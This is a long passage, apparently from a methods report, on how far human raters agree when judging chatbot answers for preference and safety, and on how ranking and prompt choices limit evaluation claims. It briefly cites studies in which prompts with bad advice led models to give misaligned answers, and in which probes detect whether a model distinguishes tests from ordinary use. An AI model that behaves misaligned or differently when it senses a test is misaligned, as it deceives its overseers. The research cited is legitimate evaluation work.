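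Early preference data gave researchers little basis for measuring agreement between annotators. OpenAI's InstructGPT and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, both from 2022, helped establish the practice of training chatbots on human choices between answers, but only one annotator judged each pair in Anthropic's data. Anthropic reported 63% agreement with its annotators. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), De Langis, Walker and colleagues had three crowd workers rejudge each of 1,000 helpfulness pairs. The comparable figure for their annotators was 59%.

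Newer datasets collect several judgments per pair of answers, but MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 were originally released with only the combined judgments. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments and calculated agreement before any filtering. For Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English.

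Other studies use experts or students. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used 16 experts to compare long AI-written research reports. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), three experts chose between answers from a counselling chatbot for people having panic attacks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates at one university read pairs of short stories by different models. They chose which story they preferred overall and which was better on each of five qualities, such as empathy.

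| Source | Raters per pair | Pairs | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 3 crowd workers | 1,000 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.25 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, MultiPref | 4 annotators | about 10,000 | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 annotators | about 12,000 | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 kept from 3 to 5 | 40,476 | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |
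| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 3 experts | 5,651 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 |
| *PanicToCalm* | 3 experts | 50 | Gwet's AC2 | 0.42 |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth*, overall preference | 7 students | 60 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.04 |

Most of these values are between 0.25 and 0.45. For a simple choice between two answers, that means two raters agree on roughly 63% to 73% of pairs.

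The 0.89 is so high because of how Nvidia processes its data. From the three to five judgments of each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those were far apart. This procedure can produce agreement even from random judgments. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always match, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. Nvidia's six-step scale weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after filtering and extra reviews that excluded about half of all annotations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reached 0.843 by keeping the three most similar judgments and removing widely split pairs, and 0.878 after also dropping near-ties. Filtering may well produce cleaner training data, but a developer shouldn't expect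 a new panel of raters to agree at anything like 0.89.

Agreement figures from small studies are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval in *PanicToCalm* runs from 0.21 to 0.62, while the interval in the study with 5,651 pairs of reports runs from 0.41 to 0.44. In the larger study, agreement also varied by topic, from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law and regulation.

#### Ties and close comparisons

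How ties are counted can change the agreement rate considerably. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, asked five experts to rank AI-written research reports, with ties allowed. Any two experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs of reports on average when a tie counted as a separate verdict. The paper reports 82.9% when a tie against a preference earns half credit, but even half credit for every disagreement would raise 55.0% only to 77.5%. Three other evaluations of research reports that the paper lists have agreement of 68% to 84%.

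Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at three systems of clearly different quality, their experts agreed substantially more often. The rubric in the short-story study had earlier produced an alpha of about 0.72 on stories that varied widely in quality, but on closely matched stories alpha averaged 0.07 over all six questions. The earlier raters also scored stories one at a time rather than in pairs, so the closeness of the pairs may not explain the whole drop. Two successive versions of a model often give similar answers, so a developer comparing them should expect low agreement even from careful raters.

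### Carelessness, unclear instructions and taste

Raters may disagree because one of them was careless, because the instructions were ambiguous, or because they want different things from an answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and also separates systematic from random variation. Whether variation is systematic or random often matters more for the standard error of a comparison than what caused it. A rater's consistent tendency across prompts adds to the rater component, while variation from one judgment to the next adds to the residual, which averaging reduces far more.

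Carelessness mostly adds to the residual. It also pulls the measured gain towards zero, because random answers favour neither version. If one of the five raters clicks at random, a true gain of 0.25 points is measured as 0.20. Carelessness slightly increases the rater component too, because the careless rater's average differs from everyone else's.

De Langis and colleagues looked for signs of carelessness by blurring the text, so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. People often skipped the ends of answers, especially those they rejected. But annotators who disagreed uncovered about the same share of the words as those who agreed (57% and 58%). Those who disagreed also read more slowly, and more of them went back and forth between the two answers. This looks more like hesitation over a hard choice than carelessness, though raters don't normally read through a small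 window, and the analysis left out the few trials in which someone read almost nothing.

Unclear instructions can affect either the rater component or the residual. If raters are asked to choose the "more helpful" answer and the instructions don't mention length, one rater may favor thorough answers on all 60 prompts while another favors short ones. When the new version writes longer answers, that difference enters the rater component. Ambiguity in a single prompt is more likely to enter the residual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements by hand and found that the prompt was ambiguous in 20% of those from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2.

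Stricter instructions usually raise agreement, but not always for good reasons. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by violence and focused strongly on getting annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the classification put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Differences in taste also add to the rater component when they concern something that differs between the two versions. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, and formatting to 20% and 32%. Errors in the answers, which some raters may miss or consider minor, contributed to 14% and 24%. A disagreement can have several causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator mistakes. This is plausible,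 but they inferred the causes from the answers alone.

One rater's choices over many pairs are better evidence of whether raters differ consistently. In the short-story study, one reader preferred the story by the reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) in 36.7% of the 60 pairs, and another preferred it in 80.0%. The average across all seven readers was 55.2%. If all seven had the same underlying preference, chance would typically move each reader's figure by only about 6 points, so at least part of the disagreement came from stable differences between readers. Hwang and colleagues similarly found that their experts gave different weight to relevance, coverage and citations when forming an overall preference.

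### Differences between groups of people

If taste varies with age or nationality, the choice of raters can shift a study's result in a predictable direction. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models side by side and chose between them. The study covered 28 models. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

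*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which ranks models by their marketing ideas, found only modest differences between countries. Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans tended to prefer OpenAI's o3. Age and gender made no significant difference to the order. Ranks can exaggerate differences between groups. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference could move one of them several places.

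People within one country can also want very different answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Participants chose among answers that the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within each country. The 21 language models in the study varied much less, and their English answers matched the values of only 41% of people.

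Answers from two versions of one model are likely to reflect more similar values than answers selected to differ. Raters then have less to disagree about, so the rater component may be small even in a diverse panel. Even when it is small, many users may be dissatisfied if neither version gives the kind of answer they prefer.

Close agreement between raters can be misleading when the panel is less diverse than the users. Suppose younger people see a gain of 0.50 points and older people see none. Five young raters could agree closely on 0.50, although the average would be 0.25 if users were split evenly between the two groups. The estimate of how much raters vary would cover only differences among young people, so the confidence interval would be too narrow for a claim about all users.

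### Why agreement does not establish improvement

In a comparison of two versions, an agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree on which prompts the new version does better on. It doesn't depend on the average gain. Adding one point to all 300 differences in the running example would raise the average gain from 0.25 to 1.25 but leave the ICC at 0.24.

Two raters can agree no more often than chance predicts even when one version is clearly better. Suppose each rater prefers the new version on 90% of prompts, and each rater's exceptions fall at random, independently of the other's. The two then agree on 82% of prompts, which is the agreement expected by chance when both choose the new version 90% of the time, so kappa is 0. The same judgments give a kappa of 0.64 if the answers appear in shuffled order and the analyst records "first" or "second" instead of "new" or "old", because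 chance agreement is then 50%.

The short-story study comes close to this situation. Alpha for overall preference was only 0.04. By the Spearman-Brown formula, even the average of all seven readers would have a reliability of about 0.22, making it a poor guide to which story in a pair was better. Yet the readers preferred GPT-5's stories to those of the older GPT-4o in 60.0% of judgments (95% interval 52.6% to 69.5%) with GPT-5's automatic reasoning setting, and in 62.9% (55.9% to 72.7%) with its high setting. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that smaller preferences can take hundreds or thousands of judgments to detect.

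The evidence for GPT-5 is still fairly weak, since all the stories came from 20 premises. Its strength also depends on how the analysis treats the readers. The study compared three pairs of models on six questions, and 11 of the 18 comparisons were significant in its main analysis. Only five were significant when the researchers resampled the seven readers to see how much the results depended on who took part.

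Better agreement doesn't always make the measured gain more precise, either. If training the raters in the running example cut the residual from 1.80 to 0.20, the ICC would rise from 0.24 to 0.71, but the standard error would fall only from 0.161 to 0.144, because most of the error comes from having 60 prompts and five raters. If the residual instead disappeared because the raters all had the same reactions, its 1.80 would move to the prompt component. The ICC would then be 0.98, but the standard error would rise to 0.224, because five raters who always react alike provide little more information than one.

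Counting each judgment as a separate result is most misleading when raters agree closely about very few prompts. Suppose five raters agree on all ten prompts, and the new version wins seven of them. An analyst who counted 35 wins in 50 judgments would get a p-value of about 0.007. But the study contains only ten separate results, and the p-value for seven wins in ten is 0.34. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and the ICC of their average was 0.996. Another nine people would probably give those responses very similar scores, but the ICC doesn't measure how the models would do on other prompts.

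### When a few votes decide the ranking

Even a very large number of human votes can also leave it uncertain which of two similar models ranks higher. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. The site ranks the models by their Bradley-Terry scores. If models *i* and *j* have scores θ*i* and θ*j*, the probability that *i* beats *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(θ*i* − θ*j*)).

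Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Removing two of 57,477 human votes (0.003%) replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

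Rankings on MT-Bench, which uses 80 prepared questions and expert raters, were much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change the top model. They suggest that the expert raters and carefully designed questions may be the reason. A wider gap between the leading models could also explain it, since they found that rankings are easiest to change when scores are close.

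The method deliberately picks the most damaging votes, and losing two votes at random would almost never change which model ranks first. In the same test on basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. The Arena result does show that the top two models were practically tied. Both were releases of GPT-4, much like the successive versions that developers compare. A claim that one was better because it ranked first would have depended on two unusual votes.

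Developers can run the same kind of check on a small study. In the earlier example with 62 wins on 100 prompts, removing four wins raises the p-value from about 0.02 to above 0.05.

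## How far raters agree about safety

Published agreement coefficients for safety ratings range from about 0.1 to above 0.9. Much of this variation seems to come from differences in the questions, the answers chosen for rating and the coefficients used.

### What safety raters judge

Some safety raters decide whether an answer could cause harm, for instance by helping someone injure another person. Others check it against a written rule, such as a ban on endorsing political candidates. Clinicians may judge whether an answer is appropriate for a vulnerable user.

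An answer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If a user mentions suicidal thoughts and the model replies with only a hotline number, the reply contains nothing harmful and may follow every rule, but a psychologist might consider it poor. A light-hearted endorsement of a soft drink may break a company's rules without putting anyone at risk.

Raters also have more room to disagree about whether an answer is harmful than about whether it follows a rule. A well-written rule should settle most cases, and a rater who judges one of those cases differently has made a mistake. Whether an answer is harmful depends on who might read it and what they might do next, and sensible people may disagree about that even after long discussion.

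### 350 conversations and 123 raters

DICES-350 is one of the most thorough public datasets on how far raters agree about safety. To build it, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) selected 350 conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Each of 123 raters in the United States judged the chatbot's last answer in every conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups defined by age and by race or ethnicity. They later removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 produced 36,400 overall verdicts.

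Each verdict combines answers to 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and breaches of company policy. Raters could answer yes, no or unsure, and a single yes made the verdict for the whole conversation "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Counting a conversation as unsafe if a rater says yes to any of the 16 questions can turn small differences between raters into large ones. Suppose one rater wrongly says yes to 1% of the questions about harmless conversations, and another to 4%. If each rater's mistakes are independent across the questions, the first will call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe and the second about 48%.

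Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, calculated Krippendorff's alpha for these verdicts within and between groups of raters. It was 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between men and women, so it was roughly 0.17 for the whole pool. At that level, with this mix of verdicts, two raters would agree about 56% of the time, compared with 47% by chance. The researchers suspect that alpha corrects too strongly for the larger number of safe verdicts, and their other measures show much higher agreement. Even so, 56% is low for a three-way choice in which one option received 60% of the verdicts.

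From a single-rater reliability of 0.17, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.38 for the average of three raters, about 0.51 for five, and about 0.96 for all 104. The full panel's average is therefore a very stable measure of which conversations people in this pool find unsafe, but the average from a panel of ordinary size is a poor one.

A stable verdict from the crowd can still differ from an expert's. A trust and safety specialist also labelled every conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the labels. The majority of the crowd disagreed with the expert label on 34% of all conversations, including 30% of all conversations where the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe.

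#### Why such a dataset is rare

Most datasets have three to five ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, point out that many also lack identifiers linking each person's ratings across items. Without them, an analyst can't tell a severe rater from one who happened to receive the worst answers. A fully crossed design, in which every rater rates every item, solves this problem but is expensive. The 104 retained raters answered more than half a million safety questions about only 350 conversations.

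Researchers can draw small panels from the dataset's large panel of raters and see how much their verdicts vary. Pandita and colleagues, among others, have used the data to simulate studies of different sizes. The dataset is less useful for estimating how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, because the people who wrote the conversations were trying to provoke them.

### Differences between individuals and between groups

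The crossed ratings also let researchers separate the variance due to conversations from the variance due to raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues did this in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) with multilevel models, another name for mixed models. They combined DICES-350 with ratings that people in the United States and India gave to 990 similar conversations, for a total of 252 raters and 101,286 verdicts. They assumed that raters perceive danger on a continuous scale, which fixed cut-offs divide into safe, unsure and unsafe.

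In the simplest model, conversations have a standard deviation of about 0.89 on that scale and raters about 0.85. These figures are logarithms of the values in the paper's table. With the residual variance fixed at 1, differences between conversations account for about 32% of the total variance, differences between raters for almost as much (28%), and the residual for 40%.

This rater variance is a difference in severity, so it matters when a different panel rates each model version. Suppose raters call about a third of answers unsafe and vary as much as these did. Two panels of five would then typically report rates 12 percentage points apart for the same answers because of severity alone.

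All the conversations in DICES involved the same kind of chatbot, so the data can't show how much raters differ in which of two versions they consider safer. This difference is the part of rater disagreement that remains in a paired comparison.

Demographics explain some of the differences in raters' severity. In the models that let demographic characteristics interact, South Asian women tended to call more conversations unsafe than White raters, and East Asian women tended to call fewer unsafe. Older raters called fewer conversations unsafe than younger ones. Raters also differed in how much their judgments changed with the severity of the content. Indigenous raters had an estimated 20% chance of calling a conversation unsafe if experts considered it benign and a 53% chance if experts considered it extreme. For White raters, the difference was 11 percentage points. This comparison is based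 on only ten Indigenous raters.

Most of the variation between raters remains after accounting for demographics. The standard deviation between raters is about 0.81 in the model with all the demographic terms and their interactions, compared with 0.85 in the model without them. The two figures may not cover exactly the same people, because 44 raters did not report their race. But they suggest that a panel balanced by age, gender and race will still produce quite different results depending on which individuals are in it.

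Prabhakaran and colleagues tested whether members of a group agree more with one another than with everyone else. They divided alpha within each group by the group's agreement with other raters. For White men the ratio was 1.26, mainly because they called conversations safe about three times as often as unsafe. For Asian women it was 0.54, so they agreed more with other raters than with each other. To test the ratios for significance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic labels among raters and recalculated the ratios. In DICES-350, only the ratio for White men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, and the pool included nine White men.

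### Offensive comments in 21 countries

DICES-350 covers only people in the United States. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions such as Latin America and Western Europe. Each person rated 40 English social media comments for offensiveness on a 5-point scale. The design is sparse, with at least three raters from each region for each of the 4,554 comments.

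Agreement was low in every region. Alpha within regions ranged from 0.09 in the region that includes China to 0.14 in North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Agreement between each region and the rest was 0.09 to 0.11, so two people from the same region agreed only slightly more than two people from different ones. When the researchers grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values, alpha ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, a wider range than across regions.

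These values probably understate agreement on ordinary comments. Half of the comments came from a sample that favoured those earlier raters had disagreed about, and all the raters read the comments in English, whatever their first language. The comments were also written by people rather than chatbots.

Still, average offensiveness scores differ widely between some countries. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) reports means above 1.2 in Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, and below 0.6 in China. Regional differences remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status. A developer who used raters in Brazil for the old version of a model and raters in China for the new one could halve the score even if both versions behaved the same.

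Davani and colleagues also took the majority verdict in each of eight regions and found that the verdicts varied most for comments that mention a religion, gender identity or sexual orientation. For one comment about transgender athletes, the majority said "offensive" in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries, and "not offensive" in the other four regions. Such differences don't cancel out in a comparison of two model versions if the new version handles these subjects differently.

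### What rare harms do to agreement coefficients

In ordinary use most answers are safe, and this makes agreement coefficients hard to interpret. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 answers.

| | Rater B says safe | Rater B says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A says safe | 94 | 3 |
| Rater A says unsafe | 2 | 1 |

Raters A and B agree on 95% of the answers. But A calls 97% of the answers safe and B calls 96% safe, so they would agree on 93.2% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.932)/(1 − 0.932), or 0.26. If half the answers were unsafe and the raters still agreed on 95%, kappa would be about 0.90.

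Kappa is also very unstable here because it depends on so few answers. It would rise to 0.48 if rater A joined rater B in calling one disputed answer unsafe, and fall to −0.03 if rater A instead switched to safe on the one answer both had called unsafe.

Kappa can fall even when the raters are as accurate as before. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones, with independent mistakes. If half the answers are unsafe, the raters agree on 89% of answers and kappa is 0.78. If 2% are unsafe, they agree on 96% and kappa is 0.42. Successful safety training could therefore lower kappa by making unsafe answers rarer.

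In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), two people checked AI-written test questions for fatal flaws. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions that both had fully rated, yet Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. Between them they flagged only five questions, and the published figures imply that both flagged just one of those.

The low coefficient is useful information, not just a statistical artefact. In the table above, the raters made seven unsafe verdicts between them, and the other rater agreed with only two. That is weak agreement for a study meant to find unsafe answers, and the 95% figure doesn't show it.

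Gwet's AC1 was designed to avoid the fall in kappa. It defines chance agreement between two categories as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of answers called unsafe. Here *q* is 0.035, so chance agreement is only 6.8%, and AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068)/(1 − 0.068), or 0.95. For the same 100 answers, kappa is 0.26 because it defines chance agreement differently. If a report includes the four counts, readers can calculate either coefficient and see how few unsafe answers the result depends on.

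### Agreement in developers' own evaluations

Meta's 2023 paper on its Llama 2 models is an early example of a developer reporting how closely its own safety raters agreed. Three annotators judged each answer to about 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. They used a 5-point scale on which the two lowest points counted as a violation. Meta measured agreement with AC2, the version of Gwet's coefficient for ordered scales. Agreement ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 between batches and averaged 0.92 for the Llama 2 chat models.

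Meta also noticed that agreement was higher for models with few violations, as one would expect from Gwet's coefficient when most answers are plainly safe. The 0.92 means that the annotators usually gave the same or nearly the same score, but it is much weaker evidence that they agreed on which answers were unsafe.

#### The clinicians' review of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's October 2025 review of sensitive conversations is closer to the comparison a developer would use to claim an improvement. OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and that they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

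How far that agreement exceeds chance depends on how common undesired answers were. If the clinicians considered half of the answers undesired, 71% to 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54, similar to or somewhat better than most preference ratings. If they considered a fifth undesired, kappa is only 0.09 to 0.28.

Clinicians' disagreement on 23% to 29% of answers doesn't by itself make an improvement of 39% doubtful, because the two kinds of percentage aren't directly comparable. Random mistakes shrink the measured improvement, as the careless rater does in the running example. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of answers at random, so that two clinicians agree about 74% of the time. If the true rate of undesired answers fell from 50% to 20%, a relative drop of 60%, the clinicians would record a fall from 50% to 29%, a relative drop of 42%.

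Systematic disagreement is more of a problem. Some clinicians may want the model to direct a distressed user to professional help at once, while others want it to listen first. If GPT-5 directs users to help at once more often, the size of the measured improvement depends on how many clinicians of each kind took part. Agreement of 74% could reflect either kind of disagreement. Separate results for each clinician would help distinguish them, as they did for the readers in the short-story study.

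#### Clear definitions and clear cases

Agreement can be much higher when raters look for something more specific. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether examples of bad advice in a prompt cause a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Human annotators labelled 320 outputs without knowing which experimental condition had produced them, and their kappa was 0.924. About 15% of the outputs were misaligned according to the final human labels. At that rate, this kappa means the annotators disagreed on only about six outputs.

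The table sets these figures side by side. They use different coefficients, so the last column isn't a ranking.

| Source | Judgment | Items | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhakaran and colleagues, DICES-350 | Any of 16 safety problems | 350 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.07 to 0.24 within groups |
| Davani and colleagues | Offensiveness | 4,554 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.09 to 0.14 within regions |
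| Meta, Llama 2 | Severity of violation | about 2,000 prompts | Gwet's AC2 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| OpenAI | Undesired answer to a sensitive message | more than 1,800 | Percent agreement | 71% to 77% |
| Liu and colleagues | Broad misalignment | 320 | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |

Two likely reasons for the high value in the last row are a concrete definition and easier cases. Liu and colleagues drew their outputs from conditions that provoked either strikingly bad answers or almost none, while the DICES conversations include many that even experts called debatable. Comparing these two studies cannot separate the effect of the definition from that of the cases.

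Comparisons within one study are more informative than comparisons between studies. When Zheng and colleagues had two people check test questions, the pair answered a yes-or-no question about fatal flaws and also rated ambiguity, solvability and other qualities on 5-point scales. Alpha was 0.32 for the yes-or-no question and ranged from −0.88 to 0.02 for the scale ratings. The researchers attributed the low agreement on the scales partly to the raters using them differently and partly to scores bunching near the top. Even a crude yes-or-no question can produce more agreement than a graded scale whose steps each rater interprets alone.

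A developer could get high agreement among raters by asking only about content that is easy to recognise, such as explicit instructions for making a weapon. That would be a sound test for those instructions, but it would not support a claim that the new version is safer in general.

### Error to average away, or information to keep

When raters disagree about safety, researchers usually combine their verdicts into one label, by majority vote or by averaging, and often publish only that label. Some researchers argue that the disagreement is itself a finding.

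One reason to combine ratings is that some raters are careless. Even in DICES, a carefully planned study, the researchers discarded the work of 19 of 123 raters, and the rest surely made mistakes too. Averaging reduces such errors. Many safety questions also have an answer that doesn't depend on taste. If a company's policy forbids certain medical advice, a response either contains that advice or it doesn't, and a rater who overlooks it isn't offering a different perspective. The gap between the expert and crowd labels in DICES fits this view, because we would expect experts who know the rules to notice breaches that others miss. Finally, a developer has to decide whether to release a model, and can't do that from opposing views alone.

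The best argument for keeping disagreement is that majority votes can hide a minority's experience. In one DICES conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of Black raters called it unsafe but only 36% of White raters did, and they suggest the history of racist violence in the United States as a likely reason. At those rates, a majority vote of five raters would label the conversation unsafe about 84% of the time if all five were Black and about 25% of the time if all five were White, but the label itself would not show that it depended on who the raters were.

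*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extends this argument to AI-generated images. It provides many ratings from a diverse pool of raters for each of 1,000 prompts, so that developers can align models with differing views of safety instead of a single one. Keeping these views separate doesn't mean every group should have its own rules. Davani and colleagues explicitly warn against drawing that conclusion from regional differences, and they don't treat any group's labels as more correct than another's.

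Both sides need to know how much of the disagreement is sincere, which the existing data show only in part. The shuffling test shows that some of it follows demographic lines more closely than would be expected by chance, a pattern that careless clicking wouldn't produce. But Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes, badly designed tasks and poor items. Having the same people rate the same items again would help.

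Much of the disagreement also depends on what raters are asked. Combining their verdicts into one label makes sense when they check an answer against a written rule, ideally with an expert to resolve the hard cases. When they judge whether people would find an answer harmful, the share who say yes is what the evaluation should measure, and there may be no single correct label.

Averaging raters' judgments is better than majority voting for comparing two model versions. Suppose 45% of raters consider the old version's answer unsafe, and 5% consider the new version's answer unsafe. A majority vote would label both answers safe and show no change, while the average would show a drop of 40 percentage points. If the shares were 51% and 49%, the majority vote would show a change from unsafe to safe, although the share had fallen by only 2 percentage points.

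The average score can improve even if the new version is worse for one group of people, and a small study is unlikely to detect this. Five raters may include only one member of the group or none, and a single member's verdicts could reflect the group or only that individual. The developer can at least publish each rater's scores along with the average, so that others can pool them with scores from later studies.

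## Why the number of prompts limits what a study can show

A developer who wants a more precise result from the running example could hire more raters without needing new prompts or answers. The table shows how much this helps, using the same invented variance components as before: 0.60 for prompts, 0.05 for raters and 1.80 for the residual.

| Raters | Prompt term | Rater term | Residual term | Standard error of the gain |
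|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.161 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.134 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.108 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |

The prompt term is 0.60/60 = 0.010 in every row. It comes from the interaction of model version and prompt, because the new version improves a lot on some prompts, improves a little on others, and gets worse on some. The true gain on a set of 60 prompts therefore typically differs by about 0.10 points from the true gain over all the prompts the developer might have used. Adding raters makes the estimate of the gain on these 60 prompts more precise but provides no information about other prompts.

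A large interaction between model and prompt can even change which model comes out ahead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a way of detecting whether a model internally distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The method compares the model's average internal activity on prompts that announce a test with its average on prompts that look like ordinary use, and very many prompts fit either description. Differences between models explained only a small share of the variance. Most of the rest was interaction between model and prompt, so different prompts ranked the models differently. The measurement involves no human raters, but it has the same weakness as a small human evaluation, and the remedy is again to average over more prompts.

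Part of the prompt component is luck in the particular answer each version gave, which can be reduced by having each version answer every prompt several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. For these questions, two answers each reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. If luck in single answers made up 0.20 of the 0.60 in the running example, unlimited answers would lower the prompt term from 0.010 to about 0.007, but raters would have far more to read.

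Miller advises against making each version always choose its likeliest next word so that it gives the same answer every time, because this changes the behaviour under test. It can also increase the variance between questions. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

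### The same mistake with words and faces

Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades. A memory experiment, for example, might test which of two kinds of words people remember better. If the analysis accounts only for chance in which people were chosen, a significant result means that other people would probably show the same difference with the same words. Treating the result as evidence about other words is a mistake that Herbert Clark (1973) named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that tests accounting for chance in only the people or only the materials could, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended number of false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, at least half of all experiments with no real effect would then look significant.

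Almost four decades after Clark's paper, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that analyses still seldom took the choice of materials into account, despite many warnings. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that many brain-imaging researchers routinely compare small sets of highly variable pictures or sounds, although most would hesitate to compare five highly variable people with five others.

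*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives the standard error for experiments that sample both people and items, such as faces or words. As in the running example, one term in it shrinks only when researchers add items. If the number of items is fixed, adding people therefore raises power only to a limit below 100%. The review illustrates this with a medium-sized effect in a design where each item appears in only one of the two conditions. If 30% of the variance comes from the items, its formula gives a maximum power of about 20% with 8 items and about 70% with 32, however many people take part.

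In an alignment study, both versions of the model usually answer the same prompts, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel and the study needs fewer of them. But the chance of detecting a real gain can still be low, even with unlimited raters. If the true gain in the running example is 0.25 points, that chance is only about 70% with 60 prompts and less than 30% with 20.

Choosing similar materials also raises power. Judd and colleagues mention researchers who edit photographs of faces to remove facial hair and other distinctive features, and warn that the results then apply only to faces of that kind. Similarly, if a developer wrote 60 prompts on one topic in one style, the gain would probably vary less from prompt to prompt and the confidence interval would be narrower, but the study would support a claim about that topic only.

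### One training method, three sets of prompts

The evaluation by Sencar and colleagues shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Three senior scholars, who had each led a team that wrote training examples, each wrote 50 of the 150 test questions. All three judged the answers to every question. The table gives their judgments comparing the baseline with the model trained on the experts' examples. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of judgments that favoured the newly trained model, and the second is the percentage that favoured the baseline. The remaining judgments were that the answers were equally good or that both had failed.

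| | Lead of Team 1 | Lead of Team 2 | Lead of Team 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's prompts | 64 / 2 | 94 / 6 | 82 / 12 | 80.0 / 6.7 |
| Team 2's prompts | 18 / 10 | 44 / 18 | 38 / 34 | 33.3 / 20.7 |
| Team 3's prompts | 24 / 10 | 36 / 18 | 62 / 20 | 40.7 / 16.0 |
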